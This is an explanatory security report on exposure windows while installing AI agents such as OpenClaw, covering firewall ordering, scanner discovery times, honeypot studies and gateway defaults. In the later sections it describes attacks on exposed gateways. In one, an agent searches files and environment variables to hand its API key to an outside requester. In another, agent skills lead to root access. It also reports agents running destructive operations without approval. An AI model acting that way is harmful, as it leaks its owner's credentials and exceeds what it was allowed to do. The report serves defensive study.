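# Exposure windows during AI agent installation, configuration and early testing

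## What is an exposure window?

An exposure window is the time during which a computer system can act, or outsiders can reach it, before a control meant to contain it is working. Such windows often open during installation, when people switch on the parts of a system one after another. One example involves OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines and direct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In *Oracle Cloud*, OpenClaw's guide to running the program on a rented server, the user first creates the server and notes its public internet address. The user then logs in from outside, updates the operating system, joins the machine to a private network, and installs OpenClaw with a command that downloads and runs a script. The user next sets the gateway, the part of the program that receives messages and commands, to accept connections only from the machine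 itself, generates an access token for it and restarts it. After that, the user returns to the cloud provider's console and deletes the rules that let the rest of the internet in. In a copy of the guide from May 2026, this last step follows a round of checks and is introduced with the words "Now that everything is working".

Other companies publish variants of the same procedure. GreenGeeks, a web host, has the user enter the key for a paid AI service in a setup wizard, confirm that the gateway is running, and then set up the firewall. ColossusCloud's *OpenClaw AI Assistant VPS Setup* has the user send the agent a test message, treats a reply as proof that setup is complete, and adds the firewall as step 8. DeployHQ's *How to Install OpenClaw on a VPS* puts the firewall at step 2, before the user has installed even the runtime software that OpenClaw needs. Each procedure produces a working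 agent behind a firewall, but they differ in how much is already running when the user turns the firewall on.

In this report, an AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a browser. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that such systems are meant to run without continuous human intervention. An agent gets access to a service by presenting a secret, which is a password, key or token. Anyone who copies the secret can act under the agent's name. A firewall, as defined by NIST, the US standards institute, controls the traffic between networks or machines with different levels of security. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the code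 inside it can reach.

Egress is traffic leaving a system. Default deny blocks all traffic that nobody has expressly allowed, and default allow permits all traffic that nobody has expressly blocked. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, which reproduces a control from NIST's catalogue, applies default deny in both directions. The OpenClaw procedures are less strict. In the Oracle guide, the user removes nearly every inbound rule and keeps the outbound default, which allows everything. DeployHQ's firewall commands also deny incoming traffic and allow outgoing traffic.

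### One window for each control

Asking how long "the agent" was exposed therefore has no single answer. Each control has its own window:

W = max(0, t_control − t_start)

Here t_start is when the system can first act or be reached in the way the control is meant to restrict, and t_control is when the control takes effect. The times below are invented. The steps follow the Oracle guide, except in the last row, where the firewall comes first.

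| Control | System can first act or be reached | Control takes effect | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rules against inbound traffic | 10:00, server gets a public address | 10:40 | 40 minutes |
| Gateway limited to local connections | 10:25, gateway starts | 10:25 | 0 |
| Filter on outbound traffic | 10:20, installation script runs | never | no end |
| Firewall on the server, set up first | 10:25, gateway starts | 10:05 | 0 |

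The "max" in the formula sets the window to zero when a control is early, as in the last row, where the firewall is active twenty minutes ahead. Those spare minutes do not make up for another control that comes late. The window also depends on the starting point. The firewall leaves no window when measured from the gateway's start, but the server was reachable from 10:00, so its window was five minutes. The control in the second row limits the damage from the window in the first, because during those 40 minutes an outsider could try the server's login service but could not connect directly to the gateway.

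Finding t_control takes some care because a restriction may not take effect when an administrator enters the command for it. The rule may contain a mistake, or the program that enforces it may not have loaded. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, recommends that an agent test its own sandbox settings, egress rules and logging each time it boots, then write a signed record of readiness to the audit log. An investigator could use this record to check when the window ended, instead of relying on when an administrator thought the control was on.

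The table also mixes inward and outward exposure. Inward exposure means that outsiders can reach the agent or the machine it runs on. ColossusCloud warns that a rented server may have all its ports open by default, and that anyone who reaches OpenClaw's gateway could send messages through the owner's chat accounts and run up charges with the AI provider. Outward exposure means that the agent, or code installed with it, can reach things it should not. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, divides outward exposure between two boundaries. One protects the host machine and its files from the agent, and the other keeps the agent from sending data to the internet and from attacking others from the sandbox.

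A firewall that blocks inbound connections by default but allows outbound ones does nothing to limit outward exposure, however early someone turns it on. Outward exposure can also begin before any language model has run, for example during package installation, which often executes code. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) point out in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that when a coding agent installs packages by itself, a person loses the brief chance to notice a suspicious name.

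Security writers have long used similar phrases for periods in the life of a software flaw. Bruce Schneier's "window of exposure", quoted in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, lasts from the time a product has a vulnerability until the vendor has written a patch and the user has installed it. *Windows of Vulnerability* traces a flaw through birth, discovery, disclosure, the release of a fix, publication and, lastly, the automation of attacks. In ISACA's *The Window of Exposure*, the most dangerous phase begins when somebody publishes an automatic attack tool. The exposure window in this report is instead a period during a system's start-up, and it can exist even if the software has no flaw. A correctly written gateway with a correctly written firewall has an exposure window if the gateway starts before the firewall. A server that was behind its firewall from the start has no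 such window, but it may still run a program that needs a patch.

The formula does not cover a setting that stays wrong permanently. The outbound rule in the Oracle guide, for example, never changes, so there is no t_control. Calling the window infinite would suggest a delay that somebody could shorten, but there is no later step to move earlier.

### Absent, late or inadequate

When something goes wrong early in a system's life, the relevant control may have been absent, late or inadequate. An absent control never existed. A late control took effect after the system could already act or be reached, and this is the only one of the three failures caused by the order of the steps. An inadequate control was working at the time but was not enough to prevent the problem.

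Safety engineering makes a similar distinction. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a hazard analysis method, lists four ways a control action can be unsafe, using an aircraft's automatic brakes as its example. The brakes may (1) not come on after landing, (2) come on when they should not, during take-off, (3) come on too late after touchdown, or in the wrong order relative to something else, or (4) come on in time but release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The handbook treats braking too weakly as a subtype of the second, because the system provided the action but with the wrong force. For containment, weak braking and early release both correspond to "inadequate", because the control took effect but fell short.

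A control can do harm if it is applied at the wrong time, as braking does during take-off. Enabling a firewall too early, for example, can lock out the person who still has to finish the installation, so ColossusCloud tells users to allow remote login before they turn it on.

A computer chip can be exposed during startup solely because its protections are enabled too late. MITRE's *CWE-1193*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, describes a product that powers on components with untrusted firmware before it enables the access controls on the chip's internal connections. Until those controls are enabled, such a component can read or alter memory and compromise the firmware that boots the whole chip. MITRE files the entry under "Incorrect Behavior Order", and the remedy is to enable the existing access controls before powering on those components.

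Agent installations often combine late controls with missing ones. In the Oracle guide, for example, the inbound rules are applied late and there is no outbound filter. If an attacker broke in through the login service at 10:15, the order of steps would be a plausible cause. If the agent leaked a key at 10:30 over an ordinary outbound connection, applying the inbound rules first would not have prevented the leak. If an outbound filter had been running from the start but allowed traffic to a chat service, and the agent posted the key there, the filter would have been inadequate. In each case, it is useful to ask whether the same control, unchanged but in force from the start, would have stopped the harm.

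A control that is in place on time can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over one of the agent's tools can exploit the old "allow" decision. Such a control has a window of zero by the formula, but it counts as "inadequate" under the test because it still fails.

### How much does the length matter?

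A simple model connects the length of a window to the risk. Suppose attacks that would succeed without the control arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate λ. The expected number of attacks during the window is λW, the probability that none arrives is exp(−λW), and the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−λW)

At an invented rate of 0.05 attacks an hour, or one every twenty hours on average, a 12-hour window gives λW = 0.6 and a probability of at least one attack of about 45%. A two-second window gives about 0.003%. For windows this short, the probability is practically equal to λW, so halving the window halves the risk. But even windows too short to worry about on one machine can deserve attention in a service that starts agents automatically, because it may open many of them. Across 10,000 two-second windows, the total exposure is about five and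 a half hours, and the probability of at least one attack is about 24%.

The model's weak point is its assumption that attacks arrive at random, which researchers have tested with honeypots, machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. *Empirical Analysis and Statistical Modeling of Attack Processes based on Honeypots* (Kaâniche, Alata and colleagues, 2007) examined 816,476 attacks on 14 honeypot installations. At the five busiest, the times between attacks did not follow the exponential distribution that random arrivals would produce. The best fit was a mixture of an exponential and a Pareto distribution, which makes very long gaps more common. *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks* (Zhan, Xu and Xu, 2016), which covered 166 addresses observed for 220 days in all, also found that arrivals departed from the model. The attack rate at one time remained correlated with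 the rate much later, which allowed the researchers to predict it with fair accuracy. Both studies counted contacts with simulated services, and most of those contacts would not have broken into a real machine, so the data are more useful for judging the pattern of arrivals than for estimating λ.

When arrivals are uneven, the formula can overestimate the average risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rate is zero half the time and 0.1 an hour the other half, so the average is still 0.05. A 12-hour window carries no risk if it falls wholly in a quiet spell and about 70% if it falls wholly in a busy one. The average is 35%, compared with 45% from the simple model. But windows opened during the same busy spell all carry the higher risk, so an operator who launches a thousand agents during that spell cannot count on the average.

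The formula is much less accurate if the installation itself alerts attackers, for instance by putting the new machine's name in a public register that they watch, because the attack rate is then highest while the window is open. The model can allow for this by replacing λW with the rate added up over the window, ∫λ(t)dt, but the average rate over a month is then a poor guide to the rate in the first minute. At one attack a minute, a two-second window carries a risk of about 3%, more than a thousand times the earlier figure. Estimating the risk therefore calls for measuring how soon outsiders find a new machine.

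Malicious code that is already on the machine can act immediately. *axios Compromised on npm* (Kurmi, 2026) describes malicious versions of a popular JavaScript library that contacted the attacker's server within two seconds of the installation command, before the installation had finished. SANS, a security training organisation, also puts the theft of credentials within seconds of installation. A firewall that starts a minute later is about as useful against such code as one that starts the next day, but a restriction already in force can help. Kurmi notes that one project whose automated build installed the malicious library reported no harm because it ran the build in a sandbox by design, although the malware still made its outbound call.

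Closing an exposure window does not recover anything stolen while it was open. A stolen key keeps working until its owner cancels it. *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, therefore advised affected organisations to remove the Axios library and to revoke or replace any credentials the malware might have reached.

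## How quickly is a newly installed system found?

Outsiders find a new machine on the public internet by its numerical address or its name. IPv4, the older kind of address, has few enough values that scanners can try them all. IPv6, the newer kind, has far too many, so a machine there is hard to find unless something reveals its address. Names used to be even harder to find, because nobody could list websites before they launched. That changed when browser makers began to require a public record of website certificates.

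### How a certificate gives away a new site

Organisations called certificate authorities issue TLS certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection. In 2011 an intruder at one authority, DigiNotar, issued a false certificate for Google, which could be used to eavesdrop on people using Google's services. Google responded in 2013 with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that should not exist.

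Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Certifiably Vulnerable* (2023), describe the steps:

1. The owner of a site asks an authority for a certificate.
2. The authority submits the certificate to one or more logs.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority adds the timestamp to the certificate and delivers it to the owner.
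5. The log publishes the entry, including the site's name, often long before the deadline.

Several major browsers show an error if a site's certificate lacks a timestamp from a public log, so an owner who wants ordinary visitors has little choice but to have the certificate logged. Anyone can follow these logs with free software and receive the names of new sites almost as soon as they appear.

Many owners obtain the certificate in the middle of the installation. *Ready or Not, Here I Come* (Kondracki, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2024) describes a sequence in which the owner rents a server, registers a name, obtains a certificate, sets up the site, secures it and launches it. Before the logs existed, the name usually became public at the launch. Now it becomes public when the owner obtains the certificate, before the site is set up, secured or launched.

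To isolate the effect of the logs, Pletinckx and colleagues ran pairs of web servers for about six months in 2021. One server in each pair had a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, and the other had a certificate that the researchers signed themselves, which no log recorded. On IPv6, the server with the logged certificate received about 2,700 packets and the other received none. On IPv4, both servers received traffic, but lookups of the logged name surged whenever the researchers obtained or renewed its certificate. The first lookup came after 23 seconds and the first web request after 84 seconds. When Scheitle and colleagues tried something similar in 2018, the first lookups took 73 to 197 seconds and the first web requests took 59 minutes to 19 days.

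In *Uninvited Guests* (2022), Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis repeated the measurement with many more names, using a system of 12 honeypots called CTPOT. Over ten weeks from November 2021, they obtained 4,657 certificates for names containing random characters that nobody could have guessed. The first request arrived 5.9 minutes after the certificate on average, and after 12 seconds in the fastest case. These names received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 IP addresses. Fewer than 2% of the visiting addresses contacted the honeypots by both name and IP address, so delaying the certificate avoids one population of scanners but not the other.

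Most of these visitors did nothing hostile. The majority went only to names that imitated well-known brands, and Kondracki and colleagues think many of them belonged to security companies looking for fraudulent sites. The researchers sorted visitors into 539 groups by the files they requested, and 105 of the groups made at least one malicious request. Separately, 675 addresses tried to log in to the honeypots' remote-access or file-transfer services. The 12 seconds therefore measures the time to first contact, and a first attack may come much later. However, the honeypots showed every visitor the same plain page, and a real application would probably have drawn more attacks.

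### Installers that anyone could complete

Early contact is most dangerous when a site has no administrator yet. WordPress, which runs about 43% of all websites, has long worked this way when installed by hand. The owner uploads the program's files, then opens a web page to enter the database details and choose an administrator's password. Whoever completes that page first becomes the administrator.

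*Abusing Certificate Transparency*, a talk Böck gave at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2017, showed how to find such pages through the logs. Within three months he found about 5,000 unfinished installations of WordPress, along with 500 of Joomla, 120 of Nextcloud and 70 of Owncloud, three other programs that people install on web servers. At the time, log entries took around 30 minutes to become public, so an owner who finished sooner was fairly safe. Böck had little sign that attackers were already using the method. His slide on the question showed a single visit from a company's survey robot.

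By 2022 attackers were using Certificate Transparency logs to find new WordPress sites. *Certificate Transparency data is used to compromise WordPress before installation* (Böck, 2022) describes how the attack usually works. A user obtains a certificate, often with an automatic tool, and then begins to install WordPress. An attacker who is following the logs completes the installation first, leaves a backdoor and restores the installer, so the owner finishes the job without noticing anything. *WordPress sites getting hacked within seconds of TLS certificates being issued* (The Daily Swig) collects reports of break-ins within minutes, and sometimes seconds, of the certificate request. Those times were reported by the site owners, so they are less reliable than the honeypot measurements. The attackers used the captured sites to flood other sites with traffic.

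The administrator's password took effect only at the end of the installation. Josepha Haden of the WordPress project told The Daily Swig that the problem affects only direct installations, because hosting companies that automate the process usually supply the configuration in advance. Josh Aas, who heads the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, said that nobody should put WordPress on the public internet before securing it. Böck had suggested in 2017 that installers should require proof that the visitor controls the server, for example by asking for a file with a random code. He reports that by May 2022 only Joomla had added such a check, and only for databases on a separate machine.

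### What new sites leave open

The 2024 study by Kondracki and colleagues measured how much else is open when a site's name becomes public. Their scanner, MAKO, followed the logs for ten weeks in the summer of 2022 and took a random 1% of the names. It examined each site at once and again after an hour, a day and a week. Each time, it sent one packet to each of 20 ports, the numbered entry points through which a machine offers its services, and requested the home page and about a hundred common directories. The researchers then removed sites that were only renewing a certificate, never offered web pages or had missing visits, which left 548,238 new domains.

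Of these, 200,421, or about 37%, tightened their security in at least one way after the first visit. On that visit, 298,530 domains had at least one sensitive service open to the internet, such as remote login, mail or a database. MAKO later found at least one sensitive port closed on 124,307 domains. Owners treated the services very differently:

| Service | New domains with it open at first visit | Share of those that closed it later | Same share among established sites |
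|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer (FTP) | 26.0% | 4.5% | about 1% |
| Remote login (SSH) | 24.9% | 4.9% | about 1% |
| Microsoft SQL Server database | 0.6% | 44.7% | 3% |
| MongoDB database | 0.5% | 55.0% | 12% |

Owners use remote login and file transfer to manage their sites, which may be why so few closed those ports. A database seldom needs to accept connections from the whole internet, and many owners closed their database ports. The last column covers sites that were renewing a certificate when MAKO found them. Their owners closed the same ports much less often, so most of the changes on new sites were probably part of setup.

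Four visits in a week are too few to show exactly when a port closes, so the researchers checked the ports of a smaller sample of 2,457 domains every two hours for a week. More than half of the sites that closed sensitive ports did so over a day after MAKO first detected them. SQL Server was an exception, with nearly 75% of its closures in the first two hours. But that percentage must be based on very few machines. If SQL Server was as rare in this sample as in the main one, only about 14 of the domains had its port open.

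MAKO also recorded web servers that disclosed they were running a version with a publicly known flaw. Among the new domains, 26,887 servers did this, and 9,857 of them stopped after a median of one day. The median for established sites with high traffic was 24 days. But only 962 of those 9,857 new servers had updated to a version without a known flaw. The other 8,895 had just hidden the version number, which makes a flawed server harder to recognise but does not repair it.

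These figures measure exposure, such as open ports, not break-ins. A remote-login service that accepts only strong keys can be open for years without letting an attacker in. For ethical reasons, MAKO tried no passwords and exploited no flaws, so its data cannot show how many of the open services attackers could have entered or did enter.

A port's later closure also doesn't prove that the owner had meant to close it earlier. The owner may have changed plans, switched the machine off or moved the site. About a quarter of the domains changed their IP addresses during the study, and MAKO always scanned the first address listed, so a port could appear to close because the domain now led to a different machine. Kondracki and colleagues excluded hosts that had closed every port from the closing rates for individual ports, since those hosts might have gone out of service. The total of 124,307 seems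 to include them, because the published rates for 14 ports imply at most about 67,500 closures, even if no host closed more than one port, and the few remaining ports are unlikely to make up the difference.

Studies also disagree somewhat about whether new sites are weaker than old ones. Kondracki and colleagues estimate that an attacker who follows the logs will find 15–25% more vulnerable hosts than one who scans only established sites. Pletinckx and colleagues studied one day of log entries from July 2022 and found that new sites were no more likely to run server software with a known flaw than sites renewing a certificate. Their test was narrower, covering four flaws in two server programs and only 986 new sites. They also found that many new sites stopped responding after the first visit, apparently because their owners took them offline to continue working. MAKO is stronger evidence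 that new sites change quickly than that they start out weaker.

The unfinished installers are clearer cases of unintended exposure, because a page that offers to complete the installation is plainly not meant for strangers. MAKO found 873 open WordPress installers on its first visits. It sampled 1% of names, so the full logs probably led to tens of thousands over the ten weeks. The installers stayed available for 12 hours on average, though this figure is rough because the gaps between visits were long. The first visitor to a CTPOT name arrived after 5.9 minutes on average, so a robot looking for installers would typically have had most of the 12 hours to use one.

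### How soon do scanners reach AI services?

Scanners can also find AI services without a certificate log. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* notes that these services listen on well-known ports, such as 11434 for Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own machine, and 18789 for OpenClaw. A scanner only has to try these ports on one address after another.

Few studies of AI services report how soon the first visitor arrived, and even fewer separate the first probe from the first attack. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) gives rough times for both. In January 2026, Fogel and Cohen put a honeypot online that imitated the gateway of OpenClaw, then known as Clawdbot. The first probes arrived within minutes, and attacks adapted to the gateway's own protocol followed within hours. OpenClaw had just become very popular, so a lesser-known program might not have drawn such tailored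 attacks as quickly.

Larger studies report the volume of traffic instead. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. That is about one interaction every 100 seconds per server, but some visitors returned constantly, and one address sent more than 60,000 requests to a single type of server. The number of different addresses is a better guide to how soon the first visitor arrives. Each server had between 717 and 1,423, or a new one every 1.4 to 2.8 hours on average. If anything, the first should arrive sooner than that, because regular scanners are counted only once and many would appear in the first days.

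As with the websites, most visitors only gathered information. About 79% of the requests to Elzer and colleagues' servers asked for the software version or the list of available models. Zenity Labs, which ran imitations of Ollama, OpenClaw and two other AI services from February to June 2026, counted roughly 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, that only checked whether a server was working or which version it ran. Such requests do no damage themselves, but an attacker can use them to choose which machines to return to.

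Elzer and colleagues also recorded attempts by some visitors to read private files, obtain cloud credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who installed such software on the security company's honeypots, and others who searched a running program's memory for the keys to paid AI services. Attackers do not need to break in to abuse a model server that requires no password. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators used the company's honeypots between March and May 2026 to supply the language model for their own tools, two of which were automatic hacking programs. These reports show that abuse happens, but they do not measure how soon it happens after a server goes online.

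Traffic to AI services is uneven, as it was in the older honeypot studies. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a campaign from October 2025 to January 2026 against Ollama servers and a text-message service, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. A general-purpose honeypot at the SANS Internet Storm Center received only 52 requests mentioning OpenClaw or any of several other AI names between 10 March and 13 April 2026. An owner who installs a server in a quiet week may see nothing for hours and could easily conclude that nobody is looking for it.

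A stolen secret can be used within a minute of being copied. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), a small independent study, left working Amazon cloud keys on a server made to look like an AI service. In the earliest case, a visitor copied a key on the second day of observation, and a different machine used it less than 50 seconds later. In six cases the key was used about 30 to 105 seconds after it was copied, and in a seventh it was used after 37 minutes. Another group of machines was still trying one of the keys 17 hours after the server had gone offline. With so few cases the exact times matter little, but someone who had to notice the theft and cancel the key by hand would have been too late in nearly all of them.

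Many exposed AI services are online only briefly, but long enough for scanners to find them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the whole IPv4 internet for open Ollama servers every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses. Half appeared on no more than five days, and 26.4% on just one. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and found that 41.6% had disappeared between scans about 72 hours apart. Some owners may have been testing a new installation and then secured it or shut it down. Others may have received a new address from their provider, in which case the server was still exposed at the new address.

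## Do AI agents arrive with safe default settings?

A scanner that reaches a new agent within minutes finds the settings the program started with. These are the defaults, which apply until somebody changes them and often take effect before the owner has read the documentation. A restrictive default puts the control in force from t_start and leaves no window, while a permissive one leaves the window open until the owner tightens the setting. If the owner never does, the control is absent rather than late.

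### From a design principle to a legal duty

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The paper credits the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made ten years earlier. Designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and those are safer closed than open. Refusing by default also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, while a faulty rule for keeping people out tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. Much the same is true of installing an agent, since an owner who cannot reach it sees the problem at once, but an agent that everybody can reach appears to work.

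CISA and partner agencies from several countries turned the principle into advice for software makers in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). They want products to be safe as delivered, at no extra charge. Many makers publish hardening guides, which tell customers what to lock down after installation. The agencies suggested "loosening guides" instead, which start from a locked product and explain the risk of relaxing each setting. A customer who does nothing, or acts late, is then still protected.

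From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires products with digital elements to "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset them to their original state. A maker and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobby project that its developer gives away, which is how OpenClaw began.

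### What OpenClaw's gateway does and stores

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, first released OpenClaw as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. The internet-scanning company Censys reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of installations it could see rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week.

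The gateway forwards messages from chat services to the agent, which consults a language model and can then use files, a browser, email and other services, according to Resecurity's *Clawdbot Moltbot the autonomous AI butler that could expose your entire digital*. The gateway also provides a control panel, a web page where the owner can talk to the agent and change its settings, so anyone who controls the panel also controls the agent.

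According to SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, an attacker who captures an agent can obtain a directory of keys, login tokens and passwords, the agent's memory of its owner, and whatever else the agent can read on the machine, such as browser profiles. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz tried this on an installation belonging to the security company Bitsight. Cruz first asked the agent for its configuration file, which did not contain the key to the paid AI service. When Cruz asked for the key itself, the agent ran commands to search configuration files and environment variables until it found the key.

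Sources disagree about whether a new agent had to ask before running such commands. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a community check of SecurityScorecard's claims against OpenClaw's code, lists human approval as the default for running tools. MITRE (2026), which investigated early OpenClaw incidents, reports that the agent needed no approval even for destructive operations. Cruz also describes no approval step. OpenClaw now has a permission mode labelled "Default (Full Access)", which makes permitted changes without a prompt. On balance, a new agent could probably do a great deal without asking, unless its owner had chosen the sandboxed mode.

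The first well-documented exposure dates from 25 January 2026. According to MITRE, a security researcher found hundreds of control panels on the public internet. The researcher read credentials for connected services from the configuration file, then asked the agent through the chat window to use its skills (add-on abilities). This led to root access (full administrative rights) inside the container, the partly isolated environment where the agent ran. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* names the researcher as Jamieson O'Reilly and classes the case as an exercise, so it shows what an attacker could have done. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* reports over 900 exposed gateways, many of them without authentication, and lists AI keys, chat-service tokens and months of private conversations among the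 data visitors could access.

### How many gateways could outsiders reach?

Later counts were far higher, but they did not all measure the same thing. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* separates three meanings of "exposed". A gateway may be reachable at a public address, recognisable to a scanner as OpenClaw even though it requires a password, or usable by a stranger without credentials. The large counts measure the first two.

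Censys searched for web pages with the titles of the Clawdbot and Moltbot control panels. Cruz scanned the program's usual port, 18789, across the internet every day and added up the distinct installations. SecurityScorecard searched first for page titles, then for the program's icon, which browsers show beside a page's name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's first figures, some of which the company has since replaced on its own page. Constantinescu (2026) reports the later total in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

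| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with one of two older titles |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Distinct installations on the usual port, added up over the period |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | 40,214 at 28,663 addresses | Matches for the program's icon |
| Constantinescu | 12 February | over 135,000 | Later total from SecurityScorecard's researchers |

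Censys' search did not include the title "OpenClaw Control", which had only just come into use. Cruz's scan missed gateways on other ports, and its total includes machines that were online for only one day. SecurityScorecard found 1.4 instances per address, possibly because an icon can appear at several ports or names on one machine.

The counts agree better when limited to control panels. SecurityScorecard's title search found 24,034 instances, and 23,505 of its 40,214 icon matches showed an active panel. Both numbers are close to the 21,639 that Censys counted about a week earlier. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* identified 17,470 by title. A figure of somewhat over 20,000 visible panels in early February therefore has better support than 40,000 or 135,000.

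SecurityScorecard's other numbers are hard to reconcile. Its breakdown by hosting company covers 4,574 addresses, but the counts for the listed companies add up to 7,122, so the list must count some addresses more than once or contain an error. The share of deployments described as vulnerable was 63% in the first release and is 35.4% on the current page. Constantinescu describes the 135,000 as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. New installations probably don't explain a threefold rise that quickly, and a change in what the company was counting seems more likely.

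The gap had widened by the end of March. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations in late March, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws. According to longform.social, Censys found 63,070 on 31 March. The two totals differ by a factor of eight, so neither should be quoted without explaining how it was counted.

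Even a correct count of reachable gateways would overstate the number of open ones, because Censys found that most of the installations it saw still required a token. However, a token offers little protection if it is easy to guess. Cruz set it to the single letter "a" and the gateway accepted it. OpenClaw (2026) fixed another weakness in version 2026.1.30. Before that, a missing default could leave the token as the literal word "undefined", which an attacker might well try.

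Some flaws in OpenClaw let attackers get around even a good token. Until version 2026.4.22, according to OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026), a visitor without credentials could read some sensitive configuration fields meant only for logged-in users. SecurityScorecard describes a malicious link that stole the token when the owner clicked it, even if the gateway accepted only local connections. Turning on token authentication earlier would not have helped in either case, because it was on from the start but inadequate.

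### Was the gateway open by default?

SecurityScorecard states that OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 "out of the box", meaning on every network address the machine has, and Constantinescu repeats the claim. Censys instead says it listens by default on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only the machine itself can reach.

Whether the default settings are safe depends on how the user installed the program. The community analysis examined version 2026.2.6-3, which was available when SecurityScorecard published its report. In an ordinary installation, the code checks the start command for an address, then the configuration file, and uses loopback if neither contains one. The configuration supplied for Docker, a popular tool for running programs in containers, selects all addresses instead. An advisory collected by GitLab about a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.9 also gives loopback as the default.

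Clawdbot's *Gateway CLI* (2026), documentation that predates the first name change, describes a safeguard that stops the gateway from listening beyond the local machine without authentication. According to the community analysis, the safeguard at first checked only whether the user had turned authentication off, so a gateway set to use a token but never given one could apparently pass. A change on 26 January made the program check that a token or password existed.

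*Network Security*, an unofficial description of the program, lists a rare case in which the loopback setting could fall back to 0.0.0.0 if the local address were unavailable. It also lists a start-up check that stops the program when this happens, so the gateway doesn't run on 0.0.0.0.

Docker needs a wider setting because a container has its own loopback address, separate from that of the machine it runs on. If the gateway listens only there, the owner's browser cannot reach it from outside the container, even on the same computer. OpenClaw's *Networking and storage* explains that the official Docker setup script selects "lan", the project's name for listening on all addresses, so that the owner can open the panel in a browser.

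A gateway that listens on all of its container's addresses is exposed to the internet only if Docker also publishes the port on the host machine and outsiders can reach that machine. A laptop behind a home router is usually out of reach, but a rented server with a public address may be reachable. By default, Docker publishes a port on all the host's addresses. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that traffic to such a port passes through Docker's own forwarding rules, so ordinary firewall rules on the host may not stop it. An owner who turned on the firewall before installing anything could therefore still have a reachable gateway.

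SecurityScorecard's statement was therefore wrong for an ordinary installation of the February version but broadly right for the Docker configuration. Even with Docker, the program refused to start on a non-local address without a token or password, so the Docker default could make the program reachable but should not have left it without authentication.

### Defaults, user changes and installation guides

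Few of the exposures can be attributed to default settings alone. The clearest candidate is a Docker installation on a rented server. An owner who followed the official script and changed nothing could have a gateway that outsiders could reach, although they would still need its token to access the agent.

Gateways that needed no password often resulted from a default setting combined with a change the owner made. Clawdbot automatically trusted connections from its own machine. Some owners installed a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on to another program. When the proxy ran on the same machine as Clawdbot, every visitor's request arrived from 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address. Xcitium points out that Clawdbot had no trusted proxies configured by default, so it treated strangers as local users and let them in. Trusting local connections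 was fairly safe until the owner added the proxy, and the owner may not have known that Clawdbot did this.

Other owners opened the gateway directly. According to Cruz, owners chose during setup whether it would listen locally, on all addresses or only on a private network. An owner who wanted to reach the agent from anywhere could choose all addresses, but the browser then would not create the identity that the control panel required, because the connection was not encrypted. The error message listed two safer routes, followed by a setting, allowInsecureAuth, for anyone who had to stay with an unencrypted connection. Cruz found that enabling this setting and using the reverse proxy were the two most common ways around the obstacle. The gateway still required a token when the setting was enabled.

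In these cases the installation was unreachable at first and became reachable when the owner changed a setting during configuration, so a firewall would have been needed from that change rather than from the program's first run. One already blocking the port could have prevented the exposure, but a safer default could not have, because the default was already safe and the owner overrode it.

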